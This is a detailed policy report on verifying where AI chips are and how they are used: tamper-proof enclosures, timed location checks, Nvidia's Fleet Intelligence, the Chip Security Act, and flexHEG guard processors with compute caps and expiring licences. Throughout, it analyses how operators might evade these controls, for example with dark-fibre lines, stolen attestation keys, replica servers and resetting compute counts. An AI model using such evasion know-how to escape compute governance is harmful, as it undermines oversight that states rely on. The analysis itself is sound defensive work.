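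Baker and colleagues consider sealing whole servers and having them stop working if they detect a breach of the rules. This would make it harder to build a secret cluster from chips that had left the declared stock. One protected processor is easier to harden than thousands of monitoring circuits spread across a chip, but Ansari points out that concentrating enforcement there creates a single point of failure.

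There is no reliable price for these protections. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that operators would tolerate a complete system, including monitoring hardware, that added 1–2% to the cost of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if it had high-level backing.

### How strong existing protection is

Current server chips are a poor guide to what an enclosure could achieve, because their makers did not design them to resist tampering by their owners. In 2025 researchers used physical attacks to defeat the protections behind confidential computing on Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). The attacks let untrusted users present attestations that two blockchain services would accept. The Hacker News (2026) reports another attack, DDRop, that works against both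 Intel's and AMD's systems.

Hardware security modules are a better guide, because their makers design them to resist physical attack. These are small computers that banks and others use to store keys and sign messages. The US standard FIPS 140 grades them, and level 4 is the highest grade. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at that level, all from IBM or Private Machines. One Private Machines product is a full server. *Private Machines*, a web page by the company's business partner HashiCorp, advertises it as the first level 4 server ready for cloud use. This suggests that a server-sized enclosure can pass the certification, though one holding several AI chips would also have to cope with their heat.

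Nobody has publicly broken the four devices, although researchers did extract a key from an older IBM model. This is only modest reassurance, because none of the four has been publicly tested against an attacker with a state's resources. Petrie and Aarne think such attackers can probably break the best current enclosures, but they do not know the cost per device, which is the figure a verifier most needs. Opening the 9,650 chips in the example would cost under $10 million at $1,000 a chip, but almost $10 billion at $1 million a chip, in which case building a secret data centre might be cheaper.

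Makers of secure hardware also keep their defences secret, because an attacker who knows where the sensors are can plan around them. Secrecy works for a bank that trusts its supplier, but two rival states would each want to examine the design. An enclosure used to verify a treaty would therefore have to stay secure after both sides had studied it, and the record of today's devices does not show that this is possible.

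A few groups are working on enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement for TamperSec, jonathan h claims that the company's product prevents even nanometre-sized modifications to AI chips. An independent attempt to break the product would be much better evidence than the advertisement.

Companies also have their own reason to invest in better enclosures, which would make their models harder to steal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for electromagnetically shielded racks around the most sensitive systems and for AI chips that protect a model even against physical attacks on the hardware. A verifier could reuse much of this technology, but not with the operator holding the keys and deciding who may open the enclosure.

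### Trust in manufacture

An enclosure does not protect against sabotage that happened before the chip was sealed inside. The states under inspection may also help design or make the equipment. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state influencing the design of an enclosure so that it is vulnerable to one kind of laser attack, which the state can later use.

At the University of Oxford, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed such threats from design to production, along with the available countermeasures. They concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, take three examples from the survey:

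- An outside supplier hides a malicious function in a ready-made circuit design that the chip designer buys.
- A factory alters the dopants, the impurities that determine how each transistor behaves.
- Someone substitutes a different piece of silicon when assembling the finished package.

A malicious function in the design, altered dopants, and a substitution in the package each call for a different check. Reviewing the design might expose the malicious function, but it cannot show what the factory made. Taking sample chips apart may miss altered dopants, because the wiring can still match the design. Inspectors can destroy only a sample, so they may miss a substitution made in only a few packages. If 1% of chips are bad, they must take apart 299 for a 95% chance of including a bad one. If 0.1% are bad, they need almost 3,000.

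O'Gara and colleagues note that as chips grow more complex, it becomes harder for an attacker to find a particular circuit, but also harder for inspectors to find a hidden one. Changes can also enter through shared design materials. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) concerns standard cell libraries, the catalogues of small circuits that engineers assemble into a chip.

Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips whose compromise would do the most damage. They also propose neutral verification bodies and ways to share production data without revealing trade secrets. For AI verification, the strictest checks would presumably go to the small processors that hold keys and sign reports, since checking every part of every GPU that thoroughly would be a huge task.

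Small processors also allow other precautions. Petrie and Aarne suggest using field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure may make physical irregularities easier to spot, and a saboteur at the factory cannot know exactly how the user will configure them. Alternatively, three processors from different manufacturers could run the same instructions, with any disagreement settled by majority vote. A single dishonest manufacturer could not then falsify the result, but using more suppliers raises the chance that one of them sabotages the machine.

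Rival states could build the equipment together. Petrie and colleagues want every party to be able to monitor the supply chain for enclosures and their processors. But joint work also gives each party a chance to commit sabotage as well as look for it.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. Their proposed device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and sends the verifier hashes of the traffic. Because the operator worries that the device might also send secrets, a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator an exact copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the device sent nothing else.

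The device also needs random numbers, and whoever chose them could use them to send out a hidden message. So each side supplies its own random number generator. Both sides commit to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two. Neither side can control the result, even if it rigged its own generator.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That is cheap compared with securing a chip factory, but the device is still only a design. It also depends on physical monitoring of the building, because an operator could otherwise bypass it by running an extra cable out of the data centre.

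## Checking where a chip is

A genuine chip in an intact enclosure can still be in the wrong country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes the usual way of smuggling Nvidia chips. A distributor or shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports them legally, relabels them and ships them to China. A seal could survive that journey, and the chips would still sign valid reports in China.

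The best-developed way to detect such a move is to time the signed report. Brass and Aarne (2024) set out the design in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They were mainly interested in enforcing US export controls, which bar sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. The method could also check locations declared under a treaty, though less well.

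### Turning a delay into a distance

A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret attestation key and sends back the signed number. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. The method can work with the server's clock alone, so the operator gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

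Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km of distance. For a round trip of $t$ milliseconds and a signal speed of $v$ kilometres per millisecond, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d_{\max} = \frac{vt}{2}$$

Suppose an operator says that a chip is in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from it in 6 ms. The chip must be within 600 km of the server. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 1,970 km away, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland. If the reply takes 40 ms, the limit is 4,000 km, and the chip could be in Singapore, Bangkok or Shanghai.

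Radio and laser links can carry a signal faster than fibre can, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier would use that figure, because no signal can travel faster.

| Round trip to Singapore | Limit if the signal used fibre | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum | Does this rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km | Yes |
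| 13 ms | 1,300 km | 1,950 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the signal used fibre |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

The round trip includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 3 ms, that adds 300 km to the fibre limit.

A chip can't sign the server's number before receiving it, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the operator can delay a reply for as long as it likes. Brass and Aarne suggest a hard time limit. If a chip misses it, the verifier cannot rule out that the chip is in a restricted country, and should investigate.

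A circle of several hundred kilometres can show that a chip has not gone to China, but a treaty verifier may need to know which building it is in. A reply that puts a chip within 100 km of central Shanghai fits a declared data centre and a secret one across the city equally well. Servers placed closer to the chips would give smaller circles, but they would be on the territory of the inspected state, whose agents could break into them. Brass and Aarne cite research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers moved the estimated location by about 700 km.

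### Slow routes and fast private lines

Internet traffic often takes a roundabout path, so delays can overstate distance. Brass and Aarne used real delays between cities and assumed that the nearest server was in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo takes 4.665 ms one way, so a chip there must be within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, although Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. The chip in Shanghai fails the check, as it should, but a chip in Tokyo with an equally slow connection would fail too.

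Some routes are much slower for their distance. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A round trip of 356 ms shows only that a chip is within 35,600 km, which includes everywhere on Earth.

The Tokyo result also assumes that the signal travelled through fibre. If it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be about 1,400 km, which just reaches Shanghai. A server in Tokyo would solve the problem, but Brass and Aarne still expect trouble with the stricter limit. After testing it on real delays between servers, they thought chips in their declared locations might fail the check more than half the time.

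A later technical outline with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, tries to locate chips more precisely over ordinary connections. Each server measures the round trip about 20 times and keeps the shortest time, since congestion can only add delay. The servers also time signals to one another to learn how delay relates to distance on local routes. They then convert a chip's delay into a distance using a curve that covers about 95% of those measurements. The outline cites tests that located ordinary networked computers, rather than AI chips, with an accuracy of about 100 km, using 80 servers in Europe and 450 in the United States.

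This calibration makes the circle smaller, but physics no longer guarantees the result. An operator could lease "dark fibre", spare fibre with no other traffic on it, and send replies faster than the servers expect. Brass and Aarne estimate that a private line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is not much for someone hiding thousands of chips. In the Singapore example, a private line would not help, because even light in a vacuum takes 13 ms to travel to Hainan and back. Near a border, the margin is too small to rule out this kind of cheating.

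When a location estimate combines measurements from several servers, an operator can also shift it by delaying replies to some servers more than others. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study in which such delays moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A verifier that only checks whether the chip is within a fixed distance of one trusted server avoids this attack, because extra delay can only make the chip fail the check.

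### Chips that do not answer, and devices that answer for them

A chip that is switched off cannot reply, so the verifier would know that it had stopped replying but not where it was. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers usually divert them.

Most chips that stop responding would do so for innocent reasons. At the fault rate in Meta's training of Llama 3, a stock of 100,000 GPUs would have about 40 hardware faults a day. Network failures, firewalls and maintenance would stop other chips from responding. The later outline therefore recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before accusing anyone, and requiring owners to report when they sell or retire a chip. A registry of chips and owners would also help distinguish scattered faults from, for example,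 500 chips that all stop responding after one company buys them.

A stolen attestation key is more serious, because the operator could put it in a small device in Singapore that answers in 6 ms while the chip trains models in Shanghai. The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel tested might expose the device, but each run takes about 2.9 seconds. Forwarding the challenge from Singapore to a chip in Hainan and back would add about 20 ms, or less than 1%, so the delay would be hard to detect unless run times varied very little.

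The design must also account for the host processor, which handles the GPU's network traffic. If the host can sign replies or use the GPU's key from a distance, the server locates the host instead of the GPU. Under the later outline, the host should only pass on messages that the GPU has signed.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip. Chinese companies can sometimes legally rent Nvidia chips located in other countries, and a chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

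### Satellites, site visits and sworn statements

Satellite positioning is much more precise, with errors of roughly 3 to 100 metres, but it is a poor check on an operator who wants to cheat, because the receiver works out its own position from weak radio signals that the operator can imitate. Brass and Aarne cite one group of researchers who imitated the signals with equipment costing about $200, and another that steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. Satellite signals also penetrate data centres poorly. The later outline suggests using Europe's Galileo system, which authenticates its signals, as a supporting check at sites near borders where timing is too imprecise, though the owner would have to install antennas.

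Internet addresses and nearby phone masts are no better for locating a chip, because an operator can route its traffic through another country or imitate a mast. Brass and Aarne cite an attack of this kind that cost less than $120.

Inspectors on site can check a chip that is switched off, but an operator can still fool them. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that US prosecutors allege smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. According to the charges, an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks. These allegations have not yet been proven in court. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but an operator can stage them or generate the images with AI.

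A sworn statement is the cheapest evidence of a chip's location to produce, and the weakest. Its value is that prosecutors can charge a company that signs a false one.

In September 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared these options. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judged timed replies and physical inspections the two best methods, with timed replies the more cost-effective. They recommended timed replies for most checks and a small number of inspections. Combining the two makes sense because they have different weaknesses. A replica server that might fool an inspector could not answer the timed challenge, because it has no key. If a device used a stolen key to answer, an inspector would notice that it was not a GPU.

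The servers would be cheap. Brass and Aarne thought a few dozen would be enough worldwide, at a total cost of less than $1 million for several years. They would put only a few on continents far from restricted countries, but perhaps one in every major city in East Asia. Transformer gives a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over a million chips, the higher figure is $12.50 per chip a year. Investigating chips that failed the check would cost extra, and slow connections could cause many chips to fail.

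### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Transformer reported in September 2025 that someone had already demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, using servers from Google's cloud service. On 10 December, Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) revealed that Nvidia was working on its own version. According to TRT World, the software uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions and estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling.

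Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence, a free tool mainly for management, generally available in May 2026. A program on each server collects readings such as temperature, power use and faults, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, where the operator can see them. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program is open-source and works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but includes signed proof of identity only for the latter two. On Hopper chips such as the H100, an owner who controls the server could presumably falsify what the tool reports.

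Participation has become less voluntary. In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia had not said whether existing partners must also enrol, and that the company does not automatically receive location data from every user.

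On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool during audits to show the US Commerce Department which chips they had and where. Nvidia said the changes were meant to "combat smuggling and diversion", according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery, and said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

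That number measures how widely customers have adopted the tool, not how well it finds smuggled chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* roughly estimates that about as many GPUs are smuggled into China in a single year, but the enrolled chips mostly belong to customers who had no objection to monitoring. Nvidia did not give a deadline or explain how it would establish location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company did not disclose any penalties. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the tool's location estimates, so its error rates are unknown, both for honest operators and for those who try to fool it.

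### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require chipmakers to verify the location of advanced AI chips and to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users. Companies would have 180 days to comply after the bill became law.

The bill's text has allowed methods other than timed replies, although supporters and critics often discuss it as if it required them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a version from July 2025, listed several acceptable methods, including regular site audits, certification by an American company that kept secure control of the chips, and timed replies to a trusted server. Infobae, an Argentine news site that relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, also describes a choice between inspections, sworn statements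 and signals from the chip. A company could therefore comply using a method that gives much weaker evidence than a timed reply.

The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill. A text drafted in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the government assess possible methods and their costs, then recommend a technically feasible set. The bill was still not law at the start of December 2026. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill.

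The chip industry has resisted the requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that they were new, untested and potentially unworkable. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* similarly calls location technology brittle and untested at scale. The complaint about testing is partly justified. Researchers have used delays to locate computers for two decades, but there is very little evidence from AI chips whose owners are trying to cheat. The claim that the requirements may be unworkable is harder to defend now that Nvidia requires customers to use a tool for the same purpose.

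Nvidia may also have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could do what the bill requires. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, another trade body, ITI, objected that the latest version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what chips run as well as where they are. ITI argued that even mentioning these methods would add to foreign customers' worries about American technology.

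### Tracking and backdoors

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, giving the United States hidden access to systems that use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denies that they could, and says its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Jacobs reports that the monitoring software can't disable a GPU or change how it behaves.

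Signing a random number does not require a backdoor. The exchange reveals the chip's identity and roughly how far it is from the server, and the server doesn't need access to the owner's data or control over the chip. But a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm that the chip does nothing else. The buyer can inspect the program on the server but still has to trust Nvidia's firmware. A location report is also useful to a rival government, even if the chip sends nothing more.

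The bill's supporters have overstated its protection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch. A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one.

Some advocates of location checks want to go further. Brass and Aarne discuss "region locking", in which a chip slows down or stops working if it cannot prove where it is. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. Even if Nvidia's denial is accurate for today's chips, foreign buyers have reason to worry about what American law might require of future ones.

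## Guard processors, operating licences and other built-in limits

Region locking is one of many rules a chipmaker could build into its hardware. A chip could also stop working once it had put too much computing into one model, or when its licence expired. These rules would prevent violations, whereas signed reports and location checks can only reveal them.

The most general proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues set out in April 2025. The original idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the four co-authors. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small guard processor, which the designers call a "guarantee processor". The guard would check the chip's work and could stop any that broke an agreed rule.

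### What the guard processor does

In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guard processor. The guard can read this traffic, encrypt it, sign statements about it or block it.

The designers want a separate processor because AI chips are complicated and their makers keep the designs secret. Petrie and Aarne point out that a guard can be smaller, simpler and slower, and that its designers could publish its full design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. The verifier would then need to understand and trust much less of the AI chip.

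Reading the traffic is not enough, though, because each chip in a large training run may seem, on its own, to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Petrie and Aarne would therefore have the operator's software declare each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of memory and storing the result in a third, as the chip performs it. The guard would repeat a random part of the calculation to check the declaration. They think a guard with about 0.5% of the computing power of a Blackwell chip would be enough.

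The checked declarations form a record of how the chips produced each result, and the guard compares this record with the rules. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most promising approach, but say it needs significant research before anyone could deploy it. They also discuss simpler methods:

- Auditors could read detailed logs, but they would see the operator's secrets and need a lot of skilled time.
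- A program could guess the type of work from its general pattern, but it would make mistakes, and an operator could keep adjusting forbidden work until it passed.
- The chip could accept work only through software that lacks forbidden functions, but developers would have to adapt their methods to it.

The guards also control which chips can work together. Each guard encrypts the data its chip sends and gives the key only to approved receivers. A chip outside the approved group cannot read the data, which helps with the problem of clusters that mix compliant and non-compliant chips. To save work, each guard uses one key for all its receivers. An attacker who broke into a single receiver could therefore read or forge messages from every chip that sends data to it. Senders could protect against forgery by periodically signing their traffic, but the attacker could still read it.

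### A cap on the computing in one model

Suppose the rule is that no model may use more than 10^26 FLOP. Petrie and Aarne's method of counting would work roughly like this:

1. The operator switches the chips off and on again to clear their memory. Each guard gives itself a new identity number and sets its count to zero.
2. As its chip works, the guard counts the operations. It could use the chip's activity counters, examine the instructions or make an estimate from power use.
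3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guard attaches a list of all the chips that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving guard merges this list with its own. If a chip appears on both, it keeps the higher count.
5. The sum of the list is the most computing that could have gone into the data. If the next operation would take the sum above 10^26, the guard blocks it.
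6. When the model leaves the cluster, the guard signs a certificate. To protect the operator's secrets, the certificate can give just the fact that the total was below the cap.

The list has a separate count for each chip to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If B reported only a total of 3,000, A's guard would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With separate counts, the guard gets the correct total of 3,000.

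For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually exchange. But sending 30 megabytes over an 800-gigabit-per-second network link takes 0.3 milliseconds, which could add up if the chips exchange many small messages. They suggest some guards could summarise the counts for whole groups of chips.

The method is only as reliable as the count in step 2. If an operator can make the activity counters show half the real work, it can train a model with twice the permitted amount of computing.

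An operator could also stop a run just below the cap, copy the half-trained model out, and bring it back later as "training data", with its compute count restarting at zero. The guard could prevent this by refusing large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had confirmed its source, or by accepting only data that had existed for, say, three months. With the three-month rule, ten runs of 10^26 FLOP could still add up to 10^27, but the nine waits between them would take 27 months. Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, as long as the guard kept a running total.

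Once a model leaves the guarded chips, its owner can train it further on other hardware or merge it with other models. Petrie and colleagues think this is unlikely to improve the model more than a roughly tenfold increase in computing would, so they suggest setting the cap conservatively. The guard could also release the model only in encrypted form, for use on other guarded chips.

A developer could also divide a system into several networks, each below the cap, and send each question to the network best suited to it. The guards would not detect that the networks were connected, because the networks exchange little data. Petrie and colleagues expect the smaller networks to perform worse, which would limit the advantage. Regulators could also look for many similar training runs happening at the same time.

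Other rules are much harder to express as a calculation. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the guard can't determine whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Firmware, retrofit or new silicon

Chipmakers could add the guard's functions to existing chips through new firmware, fit a guard to existing servers, or design one into future chips.

| Where the guard goes | Estimated time | Main advantage | Main weakness |
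|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing chips | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Needs no new parts | Relies on the chip's existing security |
| Network card in each server | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Works with different types of AI chip | Easier to separate from the chip |
| New silicon | 3.7–7.9 years | Hardest to bypass | Cannot protect chips already sold |

Firmware is attractive because Nvidia's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors that could run it. One of them, the GPU System Processor, has full access to the chip's memory. But Nvidia would have to sign the new firmware, and outsiders would struggle to confirm what it did because the chip's design is secret.

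Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the best place for a guard processor when a company or government is working without the chipmaker. This card carries traffic between servers and can often read the AI chip's memory. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia's 72-chip racks. However, GPUs in the same server or rack exchange most of their data over faster links that bypass the card. A guard on the card would have to learn about that work by reading the chips' memory, and the operator might be able to falsify what it read. Large cloud companies would also have to replace network systems they designed themselves.

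A server's management module would be easier to replace, but it is not on the main data path, so an operator could more easily feed it false readings.

The estimate for new silicon combines one to four years to change all the leading chip designs with 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier training. It starts from when chipmakers begin work in earnest. The 2.7 to 3.9 years are based on past sales, and the rest is a rough guess. If growth in computing slowed, older chips would stay useful for longer.

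The designers wanted guards ready for large-scale use by 2027. Their estimate for the quicker options would put that between 2027 and 2029, even if work had begun when they published in April 2025. They estimated that the guard and its checking software would take roughly 50 to 80 person-years of work, not counting the enclosure.

The estimates of slowdown are also calculated rather than measured. Petrie and Aarne assume that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte and compare this with an H100's speed of 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second. Encrypting the 128 gigabytes a second that can leave the chip for the wider network would then take about 0.5% of its computing power. They calculated 3% for the fast links between GPUs, but encrypting only the network traffic leaves those links unprotected. Neither figure includes the computation needed to check declarations.

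In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) expected the guard processor to be cheap compared with the AI chip. They described an effort to build a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The prototype was a starting point for research and wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements, so its price is little guide to the cost of a version that could resist attacks by a state.

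### Licences that run out

A regulator cannot reliably turn off a chip by sending it a stop signal, because the chip's owner can block the signal. Petrie and colleagues therefore regard an expiring licence as the only reliable way to turn off a chip remotely. The chip stops working when its licence expires unless the owner obtains a new one.

Offline licensing limits a chip's use without an internet connection. The regulator signs a licence, and the operator can bring it to the chip by any route, even on a memory stick. The chip checks the signature, counts its work or running time against the licence, and stops when the allowance runs out. A licence can specify the oldest firmware version that the chip may run, which forces the operator to install new rules.

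The chip could measure the allowance with a clock or a count of its processing cycles. A clock needs protection and a power supply when the chip is off. A cycle counter is simpler, but an operator could leave chips idle and save their allowance for a forbidden run. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk.

The longer a licence lasts, the more computing an operator can do after a violation is found. A three-month licence for 10,000 H100s covers about 22 million chip-hours, enough for three training runs at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the regulator found a violation just after renewing the licences, the operator could complete all three runs before the chips stopped. To prevent even one, each licence would have to cover less than 29 days. Frequent renewals are a burden, particularly in data centres with no outside connection. One remedy is a data diode,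 a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so licences can enter but nothing can leave by the same route.

In 2024 Petrie proposed a version of offline licensing that would use firmware to enforce export controls on AI chips. Some ordinary processors already have related functions. Petrie and Aarne mention Intel's Management Engine, a small processor inside many Intel chips that supports anti-theft features and licences for particular capabilities.

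The chipmaker would have to add the licence check to current AI chip firmware and sign the new version. The count would have to survive a restart, or the operator could reset it by switching the chip off. The chip would also have to reject older firmware, so that the operator couldn't reinstall a version without the check. Owners of chips already sold could decline the update unless the law or the chipmaker gave them a reason to accept it.

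Firmware licensing is also vulnerable to physical attacks. If a chip has no protection against voltage disturbances, an attacker can use them to make it accept unsigned firmware. Licensing might therefore deter a company that fears discovery, but it is a weak barrier to a state that has the chips in its own laboratory.

### Limits on bandwidth between groups

A simpler rule would limit the size of each group of chips and how fast it could exchange data with other groups. Petrie and colleagues suggested this in 2024 for operators who don't want closer monitoring. The guards in a group would agree on its members, check that their combined computing power was below the limit, and restrict traffic to the outside.

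A group of 1,000 H100s would take about 289 days to do 10^25 FLOP, and a group of 100 would take almost eight years. The bandwidth limit is meant to stop an operator from joining many such groups together.

Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips would hinder training much more than inference. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, and each training step takes ten seconds. In ordinary training, groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model would have to exchange about two terabytes of updates after every step. At one gigabyte a second, this would take 33 minutes, so training would run about 200 times slower. Inference mostly exchanges questions and answers, and the same link could carry more than 100 million words a second.

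Low-bandwidth training methods weaken this protection by having each group train separately for many steps before the groups combine their results. If the groups combined results every 500 steps, each round would take about 5,000 seconds of computing and 2,000 seconds of communication. Training would then take only 1.4 times as long as with unlimited bandwidth, although the resulting model might be worse.

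The verifier could cut the limit to one megabyte a second. The exchange would then take 23 days, while the link could still carry over 100,000 words a second. But loading a new model of that size would also take 23 days, which few honest operators would accept. Petrie and colleagues propose averaging the limit over several days, so that operators can move data quickly at the start and end of a job. Their scheme would also exempt backups that only the same group can decrypt, and could lift the limits for work a regulator has approved, such as inference with a model known to be safe. The averaging leaves room for training methods that communicate in occasional bursts, so the verifier would have to keep both the speed and the total allowance low.

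### Who controls the rules

Any function that can stop thousands of chips is a target for hackers and hostile governments. An attacker who stole the signing keys could install rules that stopped every chip. Destroying the keys could have the same effect more slowly, because nobody could renew the licences as they expired. The guard also has extensive access to the AI chip, so a flaw in the guard could expose the operator's models.

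To answer fears of spying and shutdown, the designers propose a simple, open design that anyone can examine for flaws. The guard would not need to contact anyone, and the operator could review everything that left the building. The designers also argue that encryption and the enclosure would protect the AI chip from attacks it is now vulnerable to. These replies are reasonable on spying but less convincing on shutdown.

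To prevent one thief or one government from taking control, the guard could require several parties to sign each change. If five of seven states had to sign, a thief would need five keys. But if licence renewals also needed five signatures, any three states could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues also consider having the guard accept a licence from any one of a group of governments. No single state could then turn off another's chips, but any state could keep its own running even if the rest objected.

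A guard that installs rule updates automatically could start by capping training and later enforce political censorship or favour one country's companies. Dalrymple originally planned for the first rules to restrict all later ones. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Someone would have to define a term such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to check, and put the definition in firmware that nobody could ever change.

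They offer several weaker protections:

- The guards could verify claims without enforcing any rules. They would then give governments no new power to stop work.
- Operators could commit their own chips to a rule for a fixed period, perhaps on condition that a rival did the same.
- If a licence or set of rules expired, the chip could fall back to a permanent minimum, such as a limit on the size of its group, instead of stopping.

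The permanent minimum does limit abuse, but nobody could force operators to fix a flaw in it. Petrie and colleagues also rightly argue that governments could already control AI computing by letting only licensed cloud companies buy the chips. They acknowledge, though, that automatic rules would make such control much cheaper.

Buyers might also choose chips without a guard. ActuIA's *Foster Bill*, an article about an earlier American licensing plan, warns that other countries may not accept such technology and that the extra parts would raise costs for all chip designers. The flexHEG designers hope that buyers will want the guard because it would make models harder to steal. They also expect governments to allow sales of well-protected chips to more countries. The added security might persuade a company worried about theft, but a government that distrusts the United States would want a say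 in the design and the signing keys.

A state that can make its own chips could also leave an agreement gradually by producing chips without guards. The designers' simple model suggests that an agreement could still hold if others would notice quickly and each side thought an uncontrolled race had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. This assumes that neither side sees winning the race as vastly better than the existing balance of power.

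### The American dispute over remote disabling

Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches as a security risk, and says its chips contain none. Congress has so far concentrated on location. Before the Chip Security Act appeared in 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill to track chips after sale and to prevent them from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. According to Infobae, the Chip Security Act would only reveal where chips were, and would not let anyone disable those that smugglers had diverted.

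That narrower measure is close to becoming law. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the measure in the annual defence bill. The bill still has to pass.

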